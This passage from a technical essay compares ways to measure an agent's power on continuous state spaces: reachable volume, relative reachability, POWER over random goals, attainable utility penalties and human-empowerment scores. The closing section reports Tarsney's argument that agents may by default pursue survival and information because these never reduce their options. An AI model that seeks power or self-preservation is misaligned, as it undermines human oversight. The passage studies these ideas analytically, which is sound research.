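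*C-STEP* applies the score to systems that move in continuous time. The agent can vary its controls throughout a period T, and the reachable set contains the final states of all collision-free trajectories. Its volume is the volume the agent could reach without obstacles, minus the volume of the final states whose trajectories hit an obstacle. The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth enough for each control signal to produce exactly one trajectory. The agent can then spread its final states evenly by mixing control signals in the right proportions.

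This kind of score accounts for speed as well as position. A drone flying fast towards a wall has fewer ways to avoid it than a drone hovering at the same point, so its reachable volume is smaller. The two drones would score the same if measured only by distance to the wall.

### Estimating the volume within reach of a drone

The exact volume is usually too hard to compute, so Daubt and Redder estimate it by simulation. In their drone experiment, the program simulates 150 one-second trajectories and records where each one ends. It draws the convex hull of the end points, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. It then groups the end points of the trajectories that collided, draws a hull around each group and subtracts the volume of those hulls from the volume of the first.

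The printed algorithm builds the first hull from only the collision-free end points, but the subtraction makes sense only if that hull contains all the end points. Suppose a drone could reach ten cubic metres without obstacles, and trajectories ending in the four cubic metres on one side collide. The correct volume is six cubic metres. A hull around the collision-free points already has that volume, so subtracting another four leaves two.

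The estimate counts only final positions, whereas the theorem concerns the volume of complete states. A drone's state also includes its orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, and is usually described by twelve numbers. A hull in twelve dimensions would need far more than 150 points. The simplification is sensible for avoiding collisions, but a drone that can arrive somewhere at many speeds scores no higher than one that can arrive there at only one speed.

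The period T must also be chosen carefully. If it is too long, every simulated trajectory may crash, and if it is too short, the walls make no difference. Daubt and Redder suggest setting T to the time the system takes to stop from its top speed.

They used the volume to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The navigation reward was e^(−d), where d is the distance to the target, and they multiplied it by the logarithm of the volume within reach. In a simple maze with a short narrow path and a longer wide one, the agent trained with the volume term took the wide path, while the agent trained on the navigation reward alone took the narrow path and crashed more often.

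The larger test used a simulated drone in a space of 5 by 2.5 by 2 metres, with an obstacle whose width and position changed between flights. The drone received its velocity, its distance from the goal and readings from a laser scanner. Daubt and Redder tested each trained agent on 100 maps.

| Reward used in training | Successful flights | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 82% | 6.56 s |
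| With volume, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| With volume, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With volume, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The agents with the volume term also kept further from the walls. With c = 1, the drone spent 73% less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle than the drone without the term, and with c = 0.5 it spent 86% less.

### The safety coefficient as a unit of volume

The number c is a safety coefficient in the reward

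r = e^(−d) × log(c × V).

Multiplying a volume by c is equivalent to changing its unit. If V is in cubic metres, c = 10 corresponds to a unit of a tenth of a cubic metre, and c = 0.5 to a unit of two cubic metres. The change adds the same constant, log c, to every state's score, so it does not affect a ranking by log-volume alone. Here, however, the navigation reward multiplies that constant, so the unit determines how much weight the agent gives the goal relative to open space.

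Suppose one position has a navigation reward of 0.8 and two cubic metres within reach, while another has a reward of 0.5 and four cubic metres. With c = 10 and natural logarithms, the combined rewards are 2.40 and 1.84, so the position nearer the goal is better. With c = 1, they are 0.55 and 0.69, so the roomier position is better. If the programmer kept c = 1 but recorded the volumes in litres, the nearer position would once again be the better one.

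Daubt and Redder say that a positive average reward means an average volume greater than c, but the logarithm in their formula is positive when V is greater than 1/c. The corrected threshold of 1/c fits their results better, since it rises from 0.1 to 2 cubic metres as c falls from 10 to 0.5, and the drone with the smallest c was the safest. Below the threshold, the reward is negative and becomes more negative as the drone moves closer to the goal.

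The experiment also shows that behaviour can change with the normalisation of the measure. The four drones had the same body and the same test maps, and the three with the volume term differed only in c, yet their success rates ranged from 89% to 99%.

With 100 maps, the difference between 82% and 99% is much larger than chance variation in the maps would explain, but the difference between 89% and 92% is not. Each setting has only one success rate, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Daubt and Redder acknowledge that they did not compare their method with leading safety methods, run significance tests, remove parts of the method to see which mattered, or fly a real drone. A reward for staying away from walls, or a noise-based empowerment score, might have worked as well. The test supports volume as a useful signal for avoiding collisions but gives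 no reason to prefer it as the definition of power.

### Relative reachability on a continuum

Krakovna and colleagues also measure how much an agent can reach, but they compare two states instead of scoring one. In the simplest version of their penalty, the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. If R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x, the penalty is

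(1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The penalty counts only losses in reachability, not gains. In one example, an agent stands near two vases and can break either, which gives four states depending on which vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty without discounting is 1/2. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4. An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it was at its maximum whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred.

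The weight 1/|S| is a uniform measure over the list of states, and it depends on how finely the list describes them. If the list distinguished two ways for each vase to break, there would be nine states. Breaking one vase would then make six of them unreachable, and the penalty would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

In a deterministic continuum, an integral can replace the sum. For example, if length were the base measure, an agent that seals off two metres of the five-metre corridor would receive a penalty of 2/5. This penalty can detect changes that log-volume misses. If the agent sealed off two metres at one end and opened up two new metres at the other, its log-volume would stay the same, even though it could no longer reach the original two metres. Krakovna and colleagues similarly point out that replacing a dish of sushi with a vase might leave an agent's empowerment unchanged, although the sushi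 is gone.

Noise causes a further difficulty by removing the penalty. If the error in the robot's moves has a standard deviation of one centimetre, the robot has a 68% chance of landing within a centimetre of its target and an 8% chance of landing within a millimetre. Its chance of landing exactly on the target is zero, however many times it tries. Every state other than the current one therefore has a reachability of zero, whatever the robot has destroyed, so there is no loss of reachability to penalise.

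Krakovna and colleagues have a variant that avoids this, although they designed it for state spaces so large that an agent may only get close to a given state. At every step the agent gets a reward of e^(−δ), where δ is its distance from s, instead of a reward of 1 for reaching s exactly. A miss of one centimetre earns 0.99 if δ is measured in metres and 0.37 if it is measured in centimetres. Choosing the unit of distance therefore means choosing a tolerance.

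The tolerance makes each target reachable, but the average over targets still needs a base measure. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value and learning these weights from human feedback. They also suggest averaging over a set of representative states to save computation. Either would work on a continuum, but the rule for learning the weights or choosing the representative states would then determine how much each region counts.

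### Ranking opportunity sets by volume

Economists have studied a similar question about people, which is when one opportunity set (the set of options a person can choose from) offers more freedom than another. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of this work, gives three axioms that together imply that finite sets are ranked by how many options they contain. The first is that any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom. The second is that adding another option to a single-option set increases freedom. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more.

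Counting options fails for a consumer who can buy any quantity of rice and oil within a budget, because the opportunity set is infinite. In *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments*, Pattanaik and Xu (2000) considered all sets of commodity bundles that are bounded and include their boundaries. They found four properties of a ranking which guarantee that some additive measure represents it, meaning one that scores a set as the sum of the scores of its separate parts. Ranking by volume satisfies all four properties, but volume is only one example of such a measure.

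Xu (2004), in *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice*, used a narrower class of sets and three stronger axioms to single out volume. Each set contains everything a consumer can afford at fixed prices, which for two goods is a triangle. Symmetry requires that exchanging the roles of two goods leaves freedom unchanged. Monotonicity requires that a larger budget set offers more freedom. Invariance of scaling effects requires that the ranking stay the same when the unit of any good changes.

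An example with two goods shows why these axioms lead to volume. Suppose one consumer can afford at most 4 kilograms of rice or 1 litre of oil, and another at most 2 kilograms or 2 litres. Their budget sets are triangles, each with an area of 2. If the first set offered more freedom, it would still do so with rice measured in units of two kilograms and oil in half-litres. The limits would then be 2 and 2 for the first consumer and 1 and 4 for the second. By symmetry, limits of 1 and 4 offer as much freedom as limits of 4 and 1. Limits of 2 and 2 would therefore offer more freedom than limits of 4 and 1, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the first set offers less freedom leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the two sets must offer equal freedom.

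One advantage of ranking by volume is that the ranking doesn't depend on units. Stretching an axis multiplies every volume by the same factor, so the ranking is the same whether a pendulum's speed is measured in radians per second or radians per minute. With the fixed noise that Salge and colleagues used, by contrast, the choice of unit changed the balance between errors in angle and errors in speed.

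The same property makes it hard to treat some dimensions as more important than others. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, object that symmetry makes all dimensions count equally, even for a person who cares much more about one of them. Stretching the axis of the more important good does not help, because it multiplies all volumes by the same factor. A measure that favoured that good would have to weight some quantities more than others, so it would no longer be ordinary volume.

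Kolm (2005), in *The Freedom Ordering of Budget Sets*, disputes "one and a half" of Xu's axioms and proposes measuring distance along a ray, that is, how much of a fixed basket a person can afford. If the basket has one kilogram of rice to each litre of oil, the consumer with limits of 2 and 2 can afford one of each, while the other can afford only 0.8 of each. If it has four kilograms of rice to each litre of oil, the other consumer can afford more of it. The ranking therefore depends on the basket, much as a weighted volume depends on the weights.

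The main objection to counting options also applies to volume. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a person who wants to walk home from the office. This person has less effective freedom if they are only allowed to hop home on one leg than if they are only allowed to walk, although they have one option in either case. Sen concluded that judgements of freedom cannot ignore preferences. On a continuum, a large region of useless outcomes can likewise score higher than a small region of valuable ones. Defenders of volume can reply that it measures how much choice the agent has, not how good the options are, but then a higher score need not mean that the agent can achieve more of what it wants.

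In *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, Vannucci and Savaglio (2009) extend the characterisation of volume to finite unions of convex sets, which cover most of the opportunity sets that economists study. They describe the conditions that justify the ranking as "quite unusual" and suggest that this may explain why welfare economists have ignored it.

### Thin reachable sets

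The most serious problem for the volume view is that a reachable set can be infinite and still have zero volume. A robot on a straight rail can reach infinitely many positions, but they form a line, which has zero area. The logarithm of zero is −∞, so this robot gets the same score as one bolted to the floor.

Thin sets also arise in ordinary control problems. Suppose a cart with a mass of one kilogram starts at rest, and the agent pushes it with a constant force u between −1 and 1 newton for one second. The cart ends at position u/2 with velocity u. Because u determines both, the reachable states form a line in the plane of positions and velocities, and their area is zero. If the agent can choose a new force for another second, the final position is 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and the final velocity is u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the first and second forces. The reachable set now has an area of 4, and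 its log-volume rises from −∞ to 2 bits. A noise-based score would be finite in both cases.

A longer period does not help when the state includes something the agent cannot affect. A clock, for example, has only one possible reading at the end of the period. The reachable set therefore has no width in that dimension, so its volume is zero and every state scores −∞, even though the clock makes no difference to what the agent can do. *C-STEP* avoids many such cases by using only final positions, but the choice of which variables to keep then becomes part of the measure.

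Adding an option may also leave the score unchanged, because the region it adds can have zero volume. Fayard and colleagues consider a person who can have one unit of each of two goods. They measure the area of all combinations that are no better than an available option. Here those combinations form a square with an area of 1. If the person gains the option of two units of the first good and none of the second, the region grows only by a line along the axis, and its area is still 1. They respond by requiring a higher score only when a new option adds a region of positive volume. That is reasonable if the addition is too small to notice, but here the new option doubles the amount of the first good the person can have.

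Measuring the convex hull of the reachable set can hide the problem but does not solve it. In the economics paper *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) proposed ranking sets of options by their convex hulls, so that the range of the options counts rather than their number. For example, if a robot moves along a curved rail that forms a quarter of a circle with a radius of one metre, the positions it can reach have no area, but their hull has an area of 0.29 square metres. If an engineer straightened the rail, the hull would have no area either, although the robot could travel just as far.

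Another remedy is to thicken the reachable set by including every point within a distance r of it. For a convex shape in the plane, the enlarged area is

area + r × perimeter + πr².

The perimeter of a line segment is twice its length, because the boundary runs along both sides. If r is one centimetre, two metres of straight rail get an area of about 0.04 square metres. The score is now finite and a longer rail scores higher, but r is a tolerance, much like the noise level that the volume view was supposed to make unnecessary.

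Valuations are a more general way to score thin sets. A valuation assigns scores to shapes so that the combined score of two overlapping shapes is the sum of their scores minus the score of the overlap. By Hadwiger's theorem, which *Integer-valued valuations* (2025) recalls, every continuous valuation on convex shapes that does not change when a shape is moved or turned is a weighted sum of basic measures called intrinsic volumes. In the plane, these are the constant 1, half the perimeter and the area. If the score must also be zero for every line and point, the weights on the constant and the perimeter must be zero, which leaves only area.

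The condition that thin sets score zero therefore helps single out volume among these scores. Anyone who rejects it can give the perimeter a positive weight, but must then decide how many square metres of area count as much as a metre of length. Thickening by r implicitly sets this rate by giving half the perimeter a weight of 2r. The choice can determine whether a robot on a long rail scores higher than one that can move freely around a small square.

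## The view that power is measured over possible purposes

Whether a long rail gives a robot more power than a small square depends on what someone might want the robot to do. The rail is better for carrying parcels down a street, and the square is better for cleaning a floor. Some researchers conclude that the measure should be placed on purposes rather than on states. On this view, power is the ability to get what one might want, and a region of states counts only if some goal makes it worth reaching.

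Turner and colleagues take the idea from philosophy, where one prominent account treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with many goals, while a person in handcuffs can pursue very few. The view also answers two objections to measuring power by counting or by volume, since few goals depend on exactly where a grain of dust lies, and hopping serves Sen's commuter worse than walking. However, it requires a probability distribution over goals.

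### POWER on a finite list of states

Turner and colleagues see two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Their POWER score corrects both:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a random reward function, V*(s) is the attainable utility of state s for that function, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. In the corridor of five cells, where the agent makes one move and then stays put, the average optimal value of cell 1 was 6.5. Its POWER is therefore (0.1/0.9) × (6.5 − 0.5) = 0.67, and the same calculation gives 0.75 for cell 3. These two values are the expected highest rewards among two cells and among three, so POWER is a reward per step.

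The score is at most the expected best reward anywhere in the environment, and it equals that value if the agent can reach every state in one step and can stay in any of them. Turner and colleagues also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their scores differ by at most 1 − γ. Starting in one such state instead of the other therefore makes little difference to a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1. If the corridor agent could keep moving, cells 1 and 3 would be two steps apart, and their scores could differ by at most 0.2 with γ = 0.9 and by 0.02 with γ = 0.99.

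These definitions assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards from a bounded range. A reward function is then a list of numbers, one for each state, and a distribution over reward functions is a distribution over such lists. The result depends on the distribution, as the earlier example of the dead end showed. Turner and colleagues prove, however, that most distributions, in a precise sense based on permuting the states, still favour states with more options. In a continuous state space, a reward function can't be written as a finite list with one number for each state.

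### Independent rewards on a finer grid

The simplest way to recover a finite list of states is to divide the continuum into cells and give each cell an independent, uniformly distributed reward, as in the finite corridor. An agent that can reach N cells then has a POWER of N/(N + 1). The table compares an agent at the wall, which has one metre within reach, with an agent in the middle, which has two.

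| Cell width | Cells within reach (wall, middle) | POWER at the wall | POWER in the middle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 25, 50 | 0.962 | 0.980 | 0.019 |
| 1 cm | 100, 200 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 mm | 10,000, 20,000 | 0.99990 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Halving the cell width roughly halves the gap. The middle always has the higher score, but as both scores approach 1, a tiny error in computing them could hide the difference.

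The shortfall from 1, which is 1/(N + 1), is more informative. With fine cells, it is almost exactly twice as large at the wall as in the middle. That is a difference of one bit on a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same as the gap in log-volume. Using random goals is therefore an indirect way of counting cells and adds nothing to the comparison. The measure comes from the decision to make all cells equally wide.

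Other distributions of independent rewards give different results, but no better ones. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, very large rewards are rare but possible, and the expected best of N rewards is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. As the cells shrink, both scores grow without limit and the gap between them approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Whether the gap vanishes therefore depends on how often the modeller allows very large rewards, a choice unrelated to the two positions. Turner and colleagues exclude the exponential case by requiring bounded rewards, but with any bounded distribution the expected best of N independent rewards approaches the upper limit as N grows.

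### Rewards that vary smoothly

One repair is to give neighbouring points similar rewards by drawing the reward function from a Gaussian process, a rule for generating random functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A common version sets the correlation between the rewards at two points a distance d apart to

exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. Points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and points three length scales apart have a correlation of only 0.01.

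Refining the grid now has little effect once the cells are much narrower than ℓ, because neighbouring cells have nearly the same reward. An interval of length L behaves roughly like L/ℓ independent patches. For large n, the expected best of n independent Gaussian rewards is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best reward over the interval grows roughly as √(2 ln(L/ℓ)).

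With ℓ = 1 cm, this formula gives about 3.0 for the wall and 3.3 for the middle. With ℓ = 1 mm, it gives 3.7 and 3.9. The approximation overstates the values somewhat at these lengths, but it shows that the scores now depend on ℓ instead of the grid's cell width.

The length scale ℓ can also decide which of two states has more power. Suppose one agent can choose among a hundred spots, a centimetre apart, on a single shelf, while another can choose between two rooms a hundred metres apart. If ℓ is a millimetre, the rewards at all these places are practically independent, and the expected best reward is 2.5 standard deviations for the first agent and 0.56 for the second. If ℓ is ten metres, the rewards along the shelf are almost the same, so the first agent's expected best falls to about 0.04 while the second agent's stays at 0.56.

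The length ℓ has an advantage over a grid because it has a meaning outside the calculation. It is the distance an outcome can shift before goals are likely to distinguish the two versions, and one can ask the people who will use a robot what that distance is. Using ℓ also deals with the tightly packed skills that Ji and colleagues constructed. With ℓ = 1 m, being able to put a grain of dust anywhere in a square millimetre raises the expected best reward by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation.

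But people have goals on many scales. Half a metre may not matter when parking a van, while a tenth of a millimetre matters in eye surgery, so a realistic distribution would have to mix length scales, weighted by how common each one is. The modeller must also choose the distance used to measure ℓ, which matters because a length scale that is constant in x is not constant in x². Gaussian rewards also have no upper limit, so to use them in the POWER formula, the modeller would have to squash them into a fixed range or extend the definition.

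### Rewards built from a few features

A second solution is to describe each state by a few features, such as position, battery charge and temperature, and make the reward a weighted sum of them. Choosing the weights at random then gives a random goal. There are only as many weights as features, so goals can be drawn from an ordinary probability distribution over a short list of numbers, even when the states form a continuum.

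Suppose the features are the two coordinates of a robot's position in a plane, and the weights form a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction. The best attainable reward is then how far the reachable set extends in that direction. The score is the average of this distance over all directions, which by a classical formula of Cauchy's equals the perimeter of the set's convex hull divided by 2π.

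Area therefore doesn't affect the score. A two-metre rail has a perimeter of four metres, so a robot on it scores 4/(2π) = 0.64, while a robot that can roam a square with sides of half a metre scores 0.32. Thin reachable sets get sensible values, and this particular distribution of goals determines how length compares with area, which the volume view left open. However, a robot that can stand only at the four corners of the square scores the same as one that can go anywhere inside it. No weighted sum of the coordinates ever makes the centre the best place to be, so being able to reach it adds nothing to the score. Adding the squares of the coordinates as features would let some goals favour the centre, but would also change the score.

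The range of the weights matters as much as the choice of features. In the corridor, suppose the only feature is the position x. If the weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the wall scores 0.5 and the middle scores 1, in each case half the length within reach. If the weight is always positive, larger x is better under every goal, so the far wall at x = 5 scores highest, even though the agent can move in only one direction there.

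### Attainable utility preservation

A designer who wants to limit side effects does not need an average over all goals, because a small sample may do. In a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, attainable utility preservation, the agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. For n auxiliary reward functions, it receives

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

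where R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected return for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the severity of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an action lowers the attainable return for one from 5 to 3 and raises it for the other from 4 to 5. The penalty is then λ × (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5λ. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty treats gains in ability like losses.

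The first experiments used small grid worlds with a few dozen states and drew the auxiliary rewards uniformly at random. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells but was not told to leave green patterns alone. The experimenters scored side effects by how far those patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

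The space was too large for the agent to learn independent rewards for every observation, so Turner and colleagues let it act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder on what it saw. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. This one compressed each view of 25 by 25 cells into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to obtain that reward, and 3.9 million steps learning the task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. For most tasks, they generated four sets of eight levels and trained five agents on each set. They compared these agents with others that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

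| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Equal |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | Higher |

The reductions are large, but their size is uncertain. In a separate series of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels used for training. SafeLife's states are discrete, so the study shows how to choose goals when there are too many states to list, but not when the states are continuous.

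The results depended on the source of the auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues also tried a random projection, which multiplies a coarse version of the view by random weights instead of using an autoencoder. It did much worse than the autoencoder on the first task and barely helped when the task was to remove red cells. But in the task with randomly appearing cells, it cut side effects by 48%, compared with 61% for the autoencoder.

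In further tests on the first task, Turner and colleagues let the autoencoder keep up to 64 numbers and formed up to eight auxiliary rewards from them, each a weighted sum with random weights between 0 and 1. Keeping more numbers usually led to more side effects, apparently because the rewards were harder to learn. More auxiliary rewards had helped in the small grid worlds, and the results with four and eight surprised them.

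They suggest that a single goal could work so well because attainable utility is strongly correlated across reward functions, so breaking things makes most goals harder. If that is right, the exact distribution over goals would matter less than the corridor examples imply. The random projection's poor results count against this explanation, although they may partly reflect how well the network learned each goal.

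### When two reward functions express the same goal

An average over reward functions depends on how the rewards are scaled. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want to be at the wall or in the middle. If achieving the first goal gives a reward of 1 and achieving the second gives 10, the average depends mostly on the second goal, even though multiplying a reward function by ten does not change what the agent should do.

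Potential shaping is another change that looks harmless. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a whole future these terms sum to −Φ(s), where s is the starting state, so the value of every plan from s changes by the same amount and the best plan stays the same. But the attainable utility of s falls by Φ(s). Shaping every goal with the same Φ could therefore make average optimal value rank the states in any order without changing any optimal action. Turner and colleagues largely avoid this by allowing rewards only for states, not for moves between them.

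In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) developed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) that ignores both changes. It removes any shaping by subtracting suitable averages, then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting reward functions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. A distance like this could show whether a proposed collection of goals contains the same goal many times.

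However, a correlation has to be calculated over a distribution of cases, and EPIC uses a coverage distribution over moves between states. If the distributions used in the calculation give a state no weight, its reward has no effect on the distance. Comparing goals this way therefore still depends on a measure over states.

Gleave and colleagues tested how much this matters in a continuous task where a point must move around a wall to reach a target. They compared several reward functions with the true one, using moves from a random agent, an expert, or a mixture of the two.

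| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances vary by less than a factor of two and the order never changes. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the reward in the last row, to be misleading. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where the reward is higher than at the target. The random agent seldom goes there and the expert almost never does, so Mirage looks nearly perfect under both distributions, although agents trained on it did badly. The choice of distribution can thus matter little for ordinary goals but be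 decisive for a goal that depends on a rarely visited region.

Their main theorem limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward function when another is the true one. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance and to a factor K, which reflects how much more likely certain moves are under good policies than under the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage of a finite space, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the corridor with three actions, this maximum is 7,500 with ten-centimetre cells and 750,000 with one-centimetre cells, so refining the grid can make the guarantee useless. For continuous spaces, Gleave and colleagues prove a version that assumes the reward varies smoothly and replaces K with a distance between distributions. As with Gaussian processes, the continuous case requires a metric and a limit on how quickly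 rewards can change.

In practice, the rewards of many moves are unknown. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) tested how this affects EPIC in an example with eight states. They randomly shaped the same reward a thousand times and removed the shaping each time, which should always give the same answer. The standard deviation of the answer was 0 with all moves known, 2.84 with a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

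Their own distance is less affected by missing moves but still depends on how the agent collects its data. On a 15-by-15 grid, they compared two samples of a single reward function that differed only in shaping, so the ideal distance was zero. Their distance was 0.58 when they used every feasible move, and between 0.56 and 0.64 when they used the moves of four different policies. EPIC and another earlier method gave values between 0.63 and 0.70.

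Nyanhongo and colleagues add that these sample-based methods take discrete states and actions as input, so anyone with continuous signals must discretize them first. They did this for the strategy game StarCraft II by grouping similar observations into clusters. A modeller who has only a record of moves and rewards may need a grid even to compare purposes, because two recorded positions on a continuum almost never match exactly. With a formula for the reward at every point, one can estimate the averages in EPIC's definition from random samples without a grid.

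### Goals as sets of states

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the problem of units by not using general reward functions. They want AI systems that increase human power without guessing what any particular person wants. They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, which the person either attains or does not. The ability to attain a goal is then a probability, so a goal cannot dominate the others merely because someone assigned it larger numbers.

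The current version of the score comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which appeared in August. For each goal g, let C(g) be 1 if the person is already in the goal set. Otherwise C(g) is the expected value of C(g) after the next step, multiplied by a discount factor. It is thus a discounted probability of attaining the goal. A person's power, in bits, is

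log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals, without delay, has log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. The first four are:

- Power depends only on how many goals have each level of attainability, and not on which goals they are.
- Power changes continuously with each C(g) and rises when any C(g) rises.
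- A goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect which state gives more power.
- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

Together these imply that power is some increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.

Three more axioms fix the form of the terms and the function. Power must rise when ability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which rewards reliability. Delaying all goals by the same factor must not change the ranking of states, so each term must be C(g) raised to some exponent. If life splits into two independent parts, and each goal combines a goal from one part with a goal from the other, the total power in bits must equal the sum for the two parts, which requires the logarithm.

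The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If each choice is instead a coin toss between two different outcomes, the person can reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. The score is still log₂(4 × 1/2) = 1 bit with ζ = 1, but falls to log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 with ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the scores symmetric. With ζ = 2, if chance alone picks one of k outcomes with equal probability, the score is −log₂ k, the negative of the score for full control over k outcomes.

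The result is similar to empowerment but not identical. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a fully rational person whose goals are the individual outcomes, the score with ζ = 1 is never lower than empowerment. On the slippery floor of cell 1, the score is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits.

Their score also depends on how well people choose. In one of their models, a person picks from a menu of k options and is e^β times as likely to pick the intended option as any one of the others. Power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best length is about 19 options, and a longer menu reduces the person's power. Human error limits the number of useful options, much as motor noise does for a robot.

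The choice of measure enters through the first axiom. Because the score ignores which goals are which, every goal on the list counts equally, including near-duplicates. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variants than others, that some are much broader than others, and that someone could exploit this to manipulate the score. For example, suppose one person can go to the kitchen, the garden or the workshop, and another can only go to the library. With one goal per room, the first person has 1.58 bits and the second has none. If the list contains a separate goal for each of the library's fifty shelves, the second person has 5.64 bits. A sum over goals counts each shelf in full, whereas a smooth reward prior would give the shelves less weight because they are close together.

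As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals from the model of the world, most simply by treating every state as a goal. This also makes the score easier to compute, since the value at one state follows from the values at the next. Nobody can then manipulate the list of goals separately, but the list depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, so a more detailed map of the library would again raise the score.

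In 2025, Heitzig and Potham advised against using single final states as goals, because they considered such goals too specific for complex environments and thought the set of goals would "not behave well under world model refinements". Their experiment that year still used single cells as goals, in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a simulated person. The robot's only objective was to increase the person's power, and in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. This result is encouraging for the general approach, but opening a door helps with any goal on the other side, so the experiment cannot be used to compare ways of listing goals.

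The 2026 paper also mentions replacing the sum over goals with an average over a probability distribution that the AI system updates as it learns what people want. Splitting a goal into variants would then not inflate the score, provided the variants share the weight of the original. If the four rooms have equal weight, the person with three rooms scores log₂(3/4) = −0.42 bits and the person with the library scores log₂(1/4) = −2 bits, however many shelves are listed as separate goals. The 1.58-bit gap depends on giving the library the same weight as the kitchen, and a larger weight for the library could reverse the ranking if the person mostly wants to read.

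## The view that only measure-free comparisons count

The weight of the library, a simulator's noise variance, the unit of a volume and the length scale of a random reward are all choices, and a cautious analyst could decline to make them. On this view, one state has at least as much power as another only if this holds under every base measure and every distribution of goals. If the ranking depends on which measure or distribution is used, there is no fact about which state has more power.

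Measure-free comparisons are clearest when one reachable set contains another. If an agent can reach everything from state s that it can reach from state t, then s ranks at least as high as t on any monotone score, meaning one that never falls when the reachable set grows. Counts, volumes under any base measure and the best reachable reward are all monotone. The position x = 0.5 in the corridor therefore ranks at least as high as the wall. The two can still tie, because a measure may give no weight to the extra half metre.

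Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that inclusion is enough to support some familiar claims about power. A destroyed agent has only one future open to it. If it could bring about the same future by surviving and doing nothing, survival never leaves it with fewer options. Free information never reduces its options either, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

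### Comparing noisy outcomes

When outcomes are noisy, each action sequence leads to a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent can also toss a coin to decide between two sequences, which gives it a mixture of their distributions. The hull of a state is the set of all distributions the agent can produce from it, including limits. Goals here concern only the final outcome.

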